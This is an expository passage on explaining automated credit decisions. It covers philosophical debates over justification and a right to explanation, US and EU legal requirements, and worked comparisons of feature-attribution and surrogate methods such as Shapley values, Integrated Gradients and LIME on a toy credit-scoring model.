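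This reply does not depend on people knowing why they acted. Zerilli is probably right that the reasons officials give are often poor guides to what moved them, and he is right that a credit model has no ulterior motives to hide. But the reasons officials give can still be commitments. The natural conclusion is that the institution should answer for the decision, whatever tools it used. Buijsman comes close to this in *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026). He argues that the ability to explain decisions is what matters, and that people can have it even when opaque systems support them, if AI has the right role. He opposes uses in which the system largely takes over the decision and people only check its outputs.

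### Do the actual reasons matter?

An institution that has to answer for a decision may only need good reasons for it, regardless of how the model reached it. Babic and colleagues take this position. They compare it to an appeals court, which asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not investigate what the judge was actually thinking. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, also hold that understanding why a decision is correct serves fairness, trust and the ability to contest decisions better than transparency does.

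The appeals court example is weaker than it looks. Babic and colleagues admit in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter. It would matter even if the judge had written an excellent opinion, because we care whether the judge decided for acceptable reasons as well as whether such reasons exist.

The same difficulty arises in their main example. An algorithm ranks 100 patients who need a kidney. The first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 go to healthy black patients in their twenties. This looks impossible to justify. Yet Babic and colleagues consider whether it might be justifiable after all if the order had come from a fair lottery. To use that defence, the hospital would have to know how the algorithm produced the order, which is just the kind of knowledge that justification was supposed to make unnecessary. (The defence would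 also be hard to believe. A fair lottery would put those particular 50 patients first about once in 10²⁹ draws.)

So justification can depend on explanation, at least where fairness depends on how someone reached a decision. Where only the result matters, as with a diagnosis from a scan that a biopsy can confirm, it is easier to justify an output without knowing how the model reached it.

### Are people owed an explanation?

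In 2009 the public schools of Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a system for identifying poorly performing teachers. The scoring model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Vredenburgh argues that people in this position have a moral right to an explanation, based on their interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. This is the ability to have a say in the rules, plan one's conduct around them, and get mistakes or unfair treatment corrected. The interest is weighty when an institution has power over people and they cannot reasonably avoid it.

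To plan, people need to know the decision rule and some facts about causes, such as which habits generally help borrowers to repay. To contest a decision or comment on a proposed rule, they need what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for having or applying it. She gives the example of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was turned down by several employers for low-skilled jobs after personality tests. When a friend told him that he had scored "red", his father, a retired lawyer, saw grounds for a discrimination complaint, but most applicants have no such help. Likewise, applicants who learn that an employer rejected them over their credit score cannot easily object unless they also learn that the employer was using the score as a proxy for trustworthiness, and a doubtful one.

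Vredenburgh expects the objection that providing explanations would cost too much. Detailed explanations would be useless to most people, simple ones might be inaccurate, and tailoring one to each person would be expensive. Her answer is to require a general description of the rules, along with free experts who help people use it, as caseworkers do in welfare offices. When Indiana automated its welfare system, applicants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who might have told them that they had missed a signature. She would rule out any procedure that an institution uses to impose serious harms if it is so opaque that people can't learn how to comply with it. She also says that explanation techniques for complex algorithms are available and cheap. That part of her argument depends on the techniques giving accurate explanations, since by her own account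 a false explanation is useless or harmful to the person who acts on it.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that cases where only an explanation would achieve something important, such as exposing an unjustified decision, are "too rare and scattered" to support a right to one. They also object to demanding more justification for certain automated decisions than for comparable areas of social and scientific policy. But it is hard to establish how rare the cases where only an explanation would help are, because people who never get one often do not find out that something went wrong, and Behm's own complaint depended on a friend's remark.

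For self-advocacy, an explanation has to be true and open to independent checking. Cordasco and Véliz argue that requiring full explanations of this kind would make decisions less accurate where decision-makers have to discover what makes a good candidate and cannot set the criteria in advance. They conclude that self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to them. An employer choosing a research director may be in this situation, but the Australian welfare office was not, because the law already fixed who was entitled to what. Cordasco and Véliz accept that institutions sometimes owe full explanations anyway, on grounds of legality, fairness or trust.

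Another possible ground concerns the decision-maker's duties. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that using automated systems sometimes violates duties of consideration, which concern both what decision-makers know and what they do. On this view, a lender who has no idea what its model responds to may wrong an applicant by failing to consider the case properly, even if the applicant never asks for an explanation.

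### Credit notices in the United States

Since the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, American lenders have had to state the principal reasons for denying credit or making certain unfavourable changes to existing credit. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements this duty, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". If the creditor uses a scoring system, the notice may cite only factors that were in the score, and it may not leave out a principal reason. A lender therefore could not offer the kind of explanation that Zerilli tolerates, in which a correlated factor is cited in place of the ones the model used.

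Shanklin and colleagues trace two purposes in the history of the law. One was to deter discrimination. Legislators reasoned that creditors would only "effectively be discouraged from discriminatory practices" if they knew they had to explain their decisions. This works only if the notice gives the real grounds for the decision. The existence of good reasons is not enough, because a lender who rejected people because of their race could always find something harmless to cite. The other purpose was to teach applicants where they fell short, so that they could improve their position or correct errors in their files.

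Neither purpose led to a requirement that creditors defend their criteria. The official interpretation does not even require the creditor to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A creditor can cite recent inquiries in a notice without justifying their use as a criterion, so the notice gives people less than Vredenburgh thinks they need to contest a decision.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, stated in 2022 that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025 along with much other guidance, but the statute and the official interpretation did not change. In 2026 the Bureau issued a rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, under which a neutral-looking policy could count as discrimination because of its results. The rule kept the duty to give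 reasons and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Krishnan's alternative of checking results is therefore less useful under the regulation, and knowing the actual grounds of a decision is more important.

Even an accurate notice can serve the applicant badly. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons. It compares the applicant's score with that of an approved reference profile and divides the difference among the factors, using a method based on Shapley values (a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result). It then lists the factors with the largest shares. If the reference profile has none of the four marks, short history and high utilization get only 2 points each. Delinquency and inquiries each get more, so a notice with room for two reasons would name those.

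Both factors affected the score, but addressing only one of them would not have secured the loan. Paying down the debt would have, but the notice does not mention it. If the credit bureau had misreported the applicant's utilization, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Shanklin and colleagues show that ranking factors by how much the score would fall if each one changed alone does not work in every case. Suppose the model added 4 points if an applicant had a short history, high utilization, or both. For an applicant with both, removing either one would leave the score unchanged, so this ranking would give each factor zero, although together they add 4 points. The regulation does not specify which ranking lenders should use. The educational purpose is a reason against ranking by shares in the first case, but it does not provide a general rule.

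The purposes give clearer guidance on the reference profile. The notice should explain why the lender denied the loan instead of approving it, so it makes sense to compare the applicant with someone who barely qualified. One method suggested in the official interpretation does this by finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo researchers allowed for several reference profiles, but their illustration used one at a favourable 75th percentile on every factor. Someone compared with such a strong applicant may be told about shortcomings that most successful borrowers share.

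### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), a law article with the same title as Vredenburgh's paper, still described articles 13 to 15 of the regulation as mainly granting rights to information, without a substantive right to a detailed explanation.

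The EU Court of Justice went further in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's creditworthiness as too low. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied in using the personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, so a lender could not comply by disclosing a network's weights. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. For the credit applicant, that would mean learning what difference high utilization made, which the two-reason notice does not state.

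The Court wanted people to understand a decision well enough to challenge it, but it left a practical gap. A company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side. This can take a long time, and a customer who does receive an explanation usually cannot check it against the model.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from organizations that use high-risk systems, such as a bank that scores borrowers. A person who is significantly affected by a decision, and believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Because this covers the bank's decision as well as the model's output, the bank would have to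 say what its staff did with the score. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. The Commission did not propose postponing Article 86 itself, but the article applies only to systems that those rules classify as high-risk.

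## How do feature-attribution methods calculate importance?

Feature-attribution methods give each feature a number for how much it mattered to the model's output. These numbers can help identify the principal reasons for a credit denial, which American lenders must state in their notices. In the credit example, different methods rank the four marks differently, even though the formula is known and the arithmetic is correct.

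Most of the methods compare the input x with a baseline input x′. Here the baseline can be an applicant with none of the four marks (H, U, D and I). The model, s = 4HU + 3D + 2.5I, gives the denied applicant a score of 9.5 and the baseline applicant 0, so the difference to explain is 9.5 points.

### Changing one feature

In a weighted sum, a feature's weight is how much the output changes when that feature increases by one. The gradient extends this idea to other functions. Each partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ in the gradient is the rate at which the output changes as feature i increases slightly and the other features stay fixed. Computing all of them for a neural network takes a single backward pass. For image models, researchers often display the sizes of these derivatives as a heat map called a saliency map.

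The derivatives of the credit score are 4U for short history (H), 4H for high utilization (U), 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. The applicant has all four marks, so H and U are both 1 and the gradient is (4, 4, 3, 2.5).

The gradient describes the function only very close to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how this can mislead, using the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose x is the number of missed payments. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. For someone with two missed payments, the gradient is 0, even though the missed payments are the only reason the output is not 0.

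Occlusion avoids this problem by replacing the feature with its baseline value and recording the change:

occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ).

Occlusion gets its name from image models, where researchers cover part of a picture and see how the output changes. It requires no access to the model's inner workings, only one run on the original input and one more with each feature removed. For the denied applicant, removing the marks one at a time gives occlusion scores of 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, the same as the gradient.

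These numbers add up to 13.5, 4 more than the applicant's score, because the 4 points for the pair count toward both short history and high utilization. The total can also be too low. In the variant from Shanklin and colleagues where either mark alone is enough to add the 4 points, occlusion gives both marks 0 and the total is 5.5.

### Dividing up the whole difference

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients to produce scores that do add up. Instead of taking the gradient only at x, the method follows a straight line from x′ to x and accumulates the gradients along the way:

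IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where α is the fraction of the way travelled. The scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′). At each point on the line, the output's rate of change is the sum of the contributions from the separate features, and adding up that rate over the whole line gives the total change.

On the line from the reference applicant to the denied applicant, all four marks equal α. The derivative for short history is then 4α, which averages 2 between α = 0 and α = 1, so short history gets 2. High utilization also gets 2, and delinquency and inquiries keep their 3 and 2.5. For a real network, the computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5 per cent of the integral.

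Shapley values reach the same total by another route. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how to divide a joint payoff among players when each player's contribution depends on who else is taking part. To apply his answer to a model, one treats the features as players and needs a value v(S) for every subset S of them. The simplest choice is the model's output when the features in S have their values from x and the rest have their values from x′. If N is the set of all d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

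φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all subsets S of N that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the amount that feature i adds when the features in S are already there. The first is the probability that exactly those features come before i in a random order. A Shapley value is therefore the average amount a feature adds as one switches from the baseline to the input, feature by feature, in every possible order.

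The four marks can be added in 24 orders. Short history adds 4 points in the 12 orders where high utilization comes first and nothing in the other 12, so its Shapley value is 2. High utilization also gets 2, by the same reasoning. Delinquency always adds 3 points and inquiries always add 2.5, so those are their Shapley values.

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) reach the same split without game theory in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, the Wells Fargo paper on credit notices. The short history adds 4 when utilization is at the denied applicant's level and 0 when it is at the reference applicant's level. There is no reason to prefer either level, so they average the two amounts.

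| Method | H | U | D | I | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the applicant | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Occlusion | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would name short history and high utilization if the lender used the gradient or occlusion, and delinquency and inquiries if it used Integrated Gradients or Shapley values. Each row correctly answers its own question:

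- Gradient: how fast would the score change if this feature alone began to change?
- Occlusion: how much lower would the score be if the applicant lacked this mark and kept the others?
- Integrated Gradients: how much of the 9.5 points builds up through this feature as all four move together from the reference applicant's values to the denied applicant's?
- Shapley values: how much does this mark add on average, over all the orders in which the marks could be added to the reference applicant's file?

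Occlusion suits an applicant who wants to know what to fix, while dividing responsibility for the whole score, with no point counted twice, requires one of the methods whose scores sum to 9.5. These purposes are easy to confuse. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, describes one common version of Shapley values as the answer to how the prediction would change if a feature were forced to take its baseline value, which is what occlusion measures.

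The agreement between the rows also depends on how one writes the formula. Since H is always 0 or 1, H² equals H, so 4H²U + 3D + 2.5I gives every possible applicant the same score as before. But the gradients for H and U are now 8 and 4, and Integrated Gradients gives 2.67 and 1.33. These values change because both methods use the function's behaviour between 0 and 1, where there are no applicants. Occlusion and Shapley values stay the same because they use only inputs of 0 and 1.

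### Approximating Shapley values

The number of subsets doubles with every added feature. Four features have 16 subsets and 30 features have more than a billion, so an exact calculation is usually infeasible. One alternative is to average over a random sample of orders.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced another as part of SHAP, a set of methods and free software that did much to make Shapley values popular. Their Kernel SHAP switches random subsets of features on and off, runs the model each time, and fits a weighted sum to the results:

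g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d,

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i has its real value and 0 if it is absent. This is the same kind of regression that the surrogate method LIME uses, but Lundberg and Lee worked out how much each subset has to count for the fitted coefficients to be Shapley values. A subset of k features gets the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)], where C(d, k) is the number of subsets of that size. With four features, a subset of one or three counts twice as much as a subset of two. The fit must match the model exactly when all the features are absent and when all are present. If the regression includes every subset, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, and with a sample of subsets they are estimates.

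For models built from decision trees, a later algorithm called TreeSHAP uses the trees' structure to calculate exact Shapley values in a reasonable time.

### Passing relevance back through a network

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the output of a neural network and works backwards. The output unit receives relevance equal to f(x). Each unit then passes its relevance to the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed to its weighted sum. If unit i sends the value xᵢ to unit j through the weight wᵢⱼ, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and the basic rule is

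Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) Rⱼ.

The scores in each layer have the same total, so the scores for the input features sum to f(x). Other versions of the rule add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, or give more weight to positive contributions.

The result depends on the network's structure as well as the function it computes. One network could calculate the pair's points as 4 × ReLU(H + U − 1). Short history and high utilization contribute equally to the sum inside the brackets, so the basic rule gives them 2 each. Another network could calculate 4 × ReLU(H) − 4 × ReLU(H − U), which gives the same points as the first formula for every possible applicant. When both marks are present, the second term is 0 and has no relevance to pass on, so short history gets 4 and high utilization gets 0.

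An attribution method can give different scores to two networks even when their outputs agree on all numerical inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a defect, because training can settle on either set of weights by accident. They propose an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires identical scores for networks that compute the same function. Their reasoning is good if the question is how the output depends on the input. It is less convincing if someone wants to know how a particular network computed its output, since the two networks take different steps.

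### What the axioms guarantee

Researchers don't know a feature's true importance, so they cannot check a score against it. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that experiments are also hard to interpret, because a strange result may come from the attribution method, the model, or the unnatural inputs created for the experiment. They and others have therefore defended their methods by proving that the methods satisfy certain axioms.

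Completeness requires the scores to sum to f(x) − f(x′), or to the difference from an average output if the baseline is a distribution, so they account for the whole difference without counting anything twice. It doesn't determine how to divide the difference among the features, and a method that gave all 9.5 points to delinquency would satisfy it. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that completeness also doesn't show that the baseline was sensible. The paper also warns lenders who group related features before calculating the scores that a high score for "revolving credit" does not reveal whether the problem was high utilization, a high balance or a low limit.

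Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two other models, its feature scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of several models that vote on an output, where a feature's score should be the sum of its scores from the individual models, weighted by each model's share of the vote. For the credit model, linearity lets one explain 4HU, 3D and 2.5I separately and add up the results, but it does not determine how to divide 4HU between H and U.

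The third main axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that the function does not use, so the applicant is not told that income counted against them when the function ignores it. But a feature with a zero score may still affect the output. Occlusion gives both marks zero when either one is enough for the penalty. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and this form of Shapley value also give a feature zero whenever the applicant has the same value as the baseline. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) warn that a positive score from a complete and linear method does not imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and they prove general limits on what one can infer from such scores.

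In the credit example, the three axioms together require a score of 3 for delinquency, because the term 3D involves only that feature, and 2.5 for inquiries. They also require the scores for short history and high utilization to add up to 4. A further axiom, symmetry, requires equal scores for features that play interchangeable roles in the function and have equal values, so these two features get 2 each. The gradient and occlusion satisfy all of these axioms except completeness, so the choice between the two sets of numbers depends on whether the scores should divide up the total.

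For other functions, the same four axioms allow more than one attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients credits x₁ with the whole increase in output, from 0 to 1, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature ½, because neither can raise the output while the other is at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

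Some theorems single out one method, but each holds only within limits. Integrated Gradients is the only method based on a single path from x′ to x that always satisfies symmetry, but methods that average over several paths, such as Shapley values, can satisfy it too. Shapley proved that, once v is fixed, his formula is the only one that satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry and the zero-score axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that researchers have turned models into games in many different ways, with very different results, so the formula's uniqueness does little to narrow the choice of method. The differences come largely from the baseline and from how researchers fill in the missing features.

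### The choice of baseline

Suppose the lender compares the denied applicant with someone who has a short history and none of the other marks. This person also scores 0, so there are still 9.5 points to divide. Both people have a short history, so it now gets 0 points and high utilization gets the full 4. Delinquency and inquiries again get 3 and 2.5. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give these numbers. High utilization had the joint lowest Shapley value against the original reference applicant. It now has the highest because the comparison now holds the short history fixed, although the model, the applicant and the decision are the same.

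A baseline of all zeros is common because it is easy to program, but zero may not be a meaningful value. Nobody has a height or weight of zero, and whether 0 stands for women or men is an arbitrary coding choice. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that such a baseline can produce counterintuitive scores even when the model is a weighted sum. If the baseline is the average person, someone of average height gets a score of zero for height, and the coding of gender doesn't affect the scores.

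For image models, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline. In their view, a good baseline should have an output near zero and contain no signal of its own. A slightly altered picture of something else could also give an output near zero, but traces of that picture would then show up in the scores. However, the Integrated Gradients formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a black pixel always gets a score of zero against a black baseline, even if the model recognizes the object by its black parts.

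According to Nair and colleagues, lenders commonly use a reference applicant with the best or nearly the best value on every feature, though a typical value such as the median may be more reasonable. Using the nearest point at which the lender would have approved the loan would help the applicant more. However, the boundary between approval and denial is estimated from data, and a reference that differs for each applicant is harder to explain to customers.

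A method can also average over many references instead of picking one. If half the reference applicants have no marks and half have only a short history, the average Shapley values for the denied applicant are 1 for short history, 3 for high utilization, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries.

### Filling in missing features

The baseline can also be the whole population of past applicants, in which case the scores explain why the output differs from the average output. But we then have to define, for each subset S, what the model would output if only the features in S were known, and most models cannot run with features missing. There are two usual ways to fill in the missing values.

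The marginal approach keeps the applicant's values for the features in S and draws the other values from the whole population, whether or not the two sets of values fit together. If X is a random member of the population, then v(S) is the average of f(x_S, X_rest). *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the resulting Shapley values equal the average of the Shapley values calculated against each member of the population separately.

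The conditional approach draws the missing features only from people who share the applicant's values on S, so v(S) is the average of f(X) given that X_S = x_S. The two approaches give the same v(S) if the features are independent, but they rarely are.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a very small example. Let x₁ record whether an applicant has missed a payment and x₂ whether the applicant has paid a late fee. (These labels are added here for illustration.) The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it never reads x₂. Half of all applicants have both marks, and the other half have neither. For an applicant with both, the output is 1 and the average output is ½, which leaves ½ to explain:

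| Known features | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| Missed payment only | 1 | 1 |
| Late fee only | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal column, learning about the late fee never changes the expected output, so its Shapley value is 0 and the missed payment gets the full ½. In the conditional column, everyone with a late fee has also missed a payment, so learning about the fee alone raises the expected output from ½ to 1. The fee adds ½ if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets ¼, even though the function never uses the late fee.

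Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a more general formula for a model β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ whose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The conditional Shapley value of the first feature is

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂).

The formula holds when the expected value of each feature, given the other, is proportional to the other, as it is for normally distributed features. If β₁ is 0, the model doesn't use the first feature, but that feature's score is still ρβ₂x₁/2.

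Strictly, this doesn't violate the zero-score axiom, because Shapley's theorem is about v, and v does depend on the late fee in the conditional column. But people care about whether f uses the feature. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a model that predicts the progress of diabetes. The model used only three of ten features, but the conditional method also gave nonzero scores to the other seven.

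They also found that the conditional method fails when few people share the same values. If no one else in the data has exactly the applicant's income, age or balance, any one of these values identifies the applicant's record, so knowing it makes the expected output equal f(x). The first feature added gets the whole difference, so when the scores are averaged over all orderings, every feature gets the same score, whatever the function is. Smoothing the data helps, but the scores then depend on the amount of smoothing.

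The marginal approach has a different weakness because it runs the model on combinations of feature values that do not occur. In Rozenfeld's example, it may pair an age below 16 with a driving licence. The model will produce an output for such a person, but the training data did not constrain that output.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional approach. To make the calculation practical, they allowed an approximation that treats the features as independent, which amounts to the marginal approach. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was better than the definition. In their view, importance should depend on what happens to the output when someone sets an input to a given value. Setting the late-fee entry in the lender's computer to 0 does not change the entry for missed payments, even though the two are correlated in real life. Rozenfeld agrees, and objects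 that the conditional approach treats correlations between features as if they were causal effects. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) criticizes the marginal approach instead, arguing that its scores capture only a feature's direct effect on the output and leave out root causes that work through other features.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice should depend on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict defaults on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their population averages, starting with the top-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly how much the prediction changes when that feature is set to its average.

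Their other experiment used gene activity data from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also credited genes the model had ignored. A biologist looking for genes to test would prefer that ranking, but for learning about the disease rather than for explaining the model.

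The marginal approach is better suited to explaining why the model gave a particular output. Conditional scores reflect what one could infer about the output from knowing a feature. Chen and colleagues suggest using them to detect a model that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature its developers had excluded. But Sundararajan and Najmi point out that an auditor could misread the same scores as proof that the model uses the excluded feature itself. A lender that used conditional scores to choose its principal reasons might violate Regulation B by telling the applicant that a late fee had counted against them when the model never read that entry.

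## How do surrogate models and counterfactual explanations work?

Feature scores divide one output among the input features, but applicants often want to know what the model would do with a different application. A surrogate model is a simpler model they can try on other inputs, while a counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the output.

### LIME

The best-known method for fitting a local surrogate is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It needs no access to the model's inner workings, only the ability to run it. To explain the output for an input x, the procedure is:

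1. Describe x as a list of components that people can recognize and that can be present (1) or absent (0). For a text these may be words, and for an image, patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many variations of x by switching off random sets of components, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches. For a loan application, as Fleisher describes it, the variations may have a different salary or total debt.
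3. Run the model on each variation z and record the output f(z).
4. Give each variation a weight, exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from x. The width σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Fit a weighted sum g to the recorded outputs, so that the squared errors (f(z) − g(z))², multiplied by the weights, have the smallest possible total. Only K components may have a coefficient other than zero. A regression technique called the lasso picks them, and ordinary least squares then sets their coefficients.
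6. Report the K coefficients as the explanation.

LIME can also use surrogates other than a weighted sum, such as a small decision tree. In general, it looks for the g that minimizes L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates f under the weights π, and Ω measures how complex g is. For a decision tree, Ω could be its depth.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and classified 94 per cent of held-out posts correctly. For one post, the most important words included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, 99 per cent of them in the atheism class. The classifier's reliance on such words was not apparent from its accuracy.

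The method can only reveal patterns that its components can represent. If a model labels photographs as retro because they are sepia, no selection of patches will reveal this pattern, because every patch is sepia. A weighted sum may also fit badly if the model's output curves sharply near x. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the sampled variations and showing the result to the user.

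### The choice of neighbourhood

The denied applicant in the credit example has all four marks, so switching marks off produces 16 files, few enough to run every one. If all 16 count equally, the best-fitting surrogate is

g = −1 + 2H + 2U + 3D + 2.5I.

The surrogate model's coefficients are the same as the Shapley values. The surrogate explains about 85 per cent of the variance in the score, but it is off by one point on every file, and it gives this applicant 8.5 instead of 9.5.

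If only the applicant's own file and the four files with one mark removed count, the surrogate becomes

g = −4 + 4H + 4U + 3D + 2.5I.

These coefficients are the same as the occlusion scores. The surrogate matches the real scores of all five files exactly, but it is badly wrong further away. For example, it gives −4 to someone with no marks, whose real score is 0.

LIME's weights allow any result in between. If each removed mark halves a file's weight, short history and high utilization get 2.67 each and rank below delinquency and above inquiries. If each removed mark cuts the weight to a quarter, they get 3.2 each and rank first. A lender that can give only two reasons could therefore name different ones depending on σ, a setting that has nothing to do with the applicant or the model.

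The choice matters even more if the applicant uses the surrogate to plan. The lender denies applications with scores above 6. According to the surrogate fitted with equal weight on all 16 files, removing the delinquency would lower the score to 5.5 and removing the inquiries would lower it to 6, so either change would secure the loan. Removing the short history or the high utilization would lower it only to 6.5, so the application would still be denied. All four predictions are wrong, because removing either the short history or the high utilization reverses the denial, while removing only the delinquency or only the inquiries does not.

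When a function is curved, even the direction a local linear model gives for a feature's effect can depend on the range over which the model is fitted. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give an example with a single feature in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Someone wants a score of −10 or lower. A line fitted very close to their current feature value implies that a value of −2.5 would achieve this, but the real score there is 91.5. Lines fitted over wider ranges are flat or slope the other way.

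When a model has more features than the one in the credit example, LIME has to rely on a sample of variations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting the surrogate adds uncertainty that users should not overlook. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) replaces the weighted sum with non-linear local models and measures their fit by comparing their predicted probabilities with the original model's on 50,000 synthetic inputs within a chosen radius. Non-linear surrogates can match the model over a larger region than linear ones can, but someone still has to choose the radius.

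### Global surrogates and fidelity scores

A global surrogate imitates the model over all inputs. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, use a decision tree as the surrogate, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions. Their algorithm estimates how the inputs are distributed and grows the tree one question at a time. At each branch, it generates new inputs that would reach it, runs the model on them, and picks the question that best separates the model's outputs. Because the model labels these inputs, the algorithm can generate as many as it needs, which helps deep in the tree, where few of the original records are left.

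A tree with four questions reproduces every decision of the credit model:

- Does the applicant have a short history? If not, approve.
- Is utilization high? If not, approve.
- Is there a delinquency? If so, deny.
- Are there many recent inquiries? If so, deny. Otherwise, approve.

A tree whose first question is about utilization is just as accurate, so the order of the questions does not show that the lender cares most about history. Larger trees can vary much more. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one model of diabetes risk, generating 20,000 inputs for each question. On average, two of these trees had the same question at 67 per cent of corresponding positions, compared with 25 per cent for an older extraction method.

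A fidelity score measures how closely a surrogate's outputs match the model's. For decisions, it can simply be the share of test inputs on which the two agree. For numerical outputs, a common choice is

R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the model's average output. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always gives the average scores 0.

Neither formula includes the true outcomes, so a surrogate can be faithful to a bad model. Bastani and colleagues trained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on prostate cancer data, then extracted a single tree from it as a surrogate. On F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, the forest scored 0.749 against the true labels, while the tree scored 0.900 against the forest's outputs. Even a faithful surrogate can miss the small part of the model that made the model worth using. In *Faithful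 to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks and found that several had high fidelity but predicted the data worse than linear models trained on it directly.

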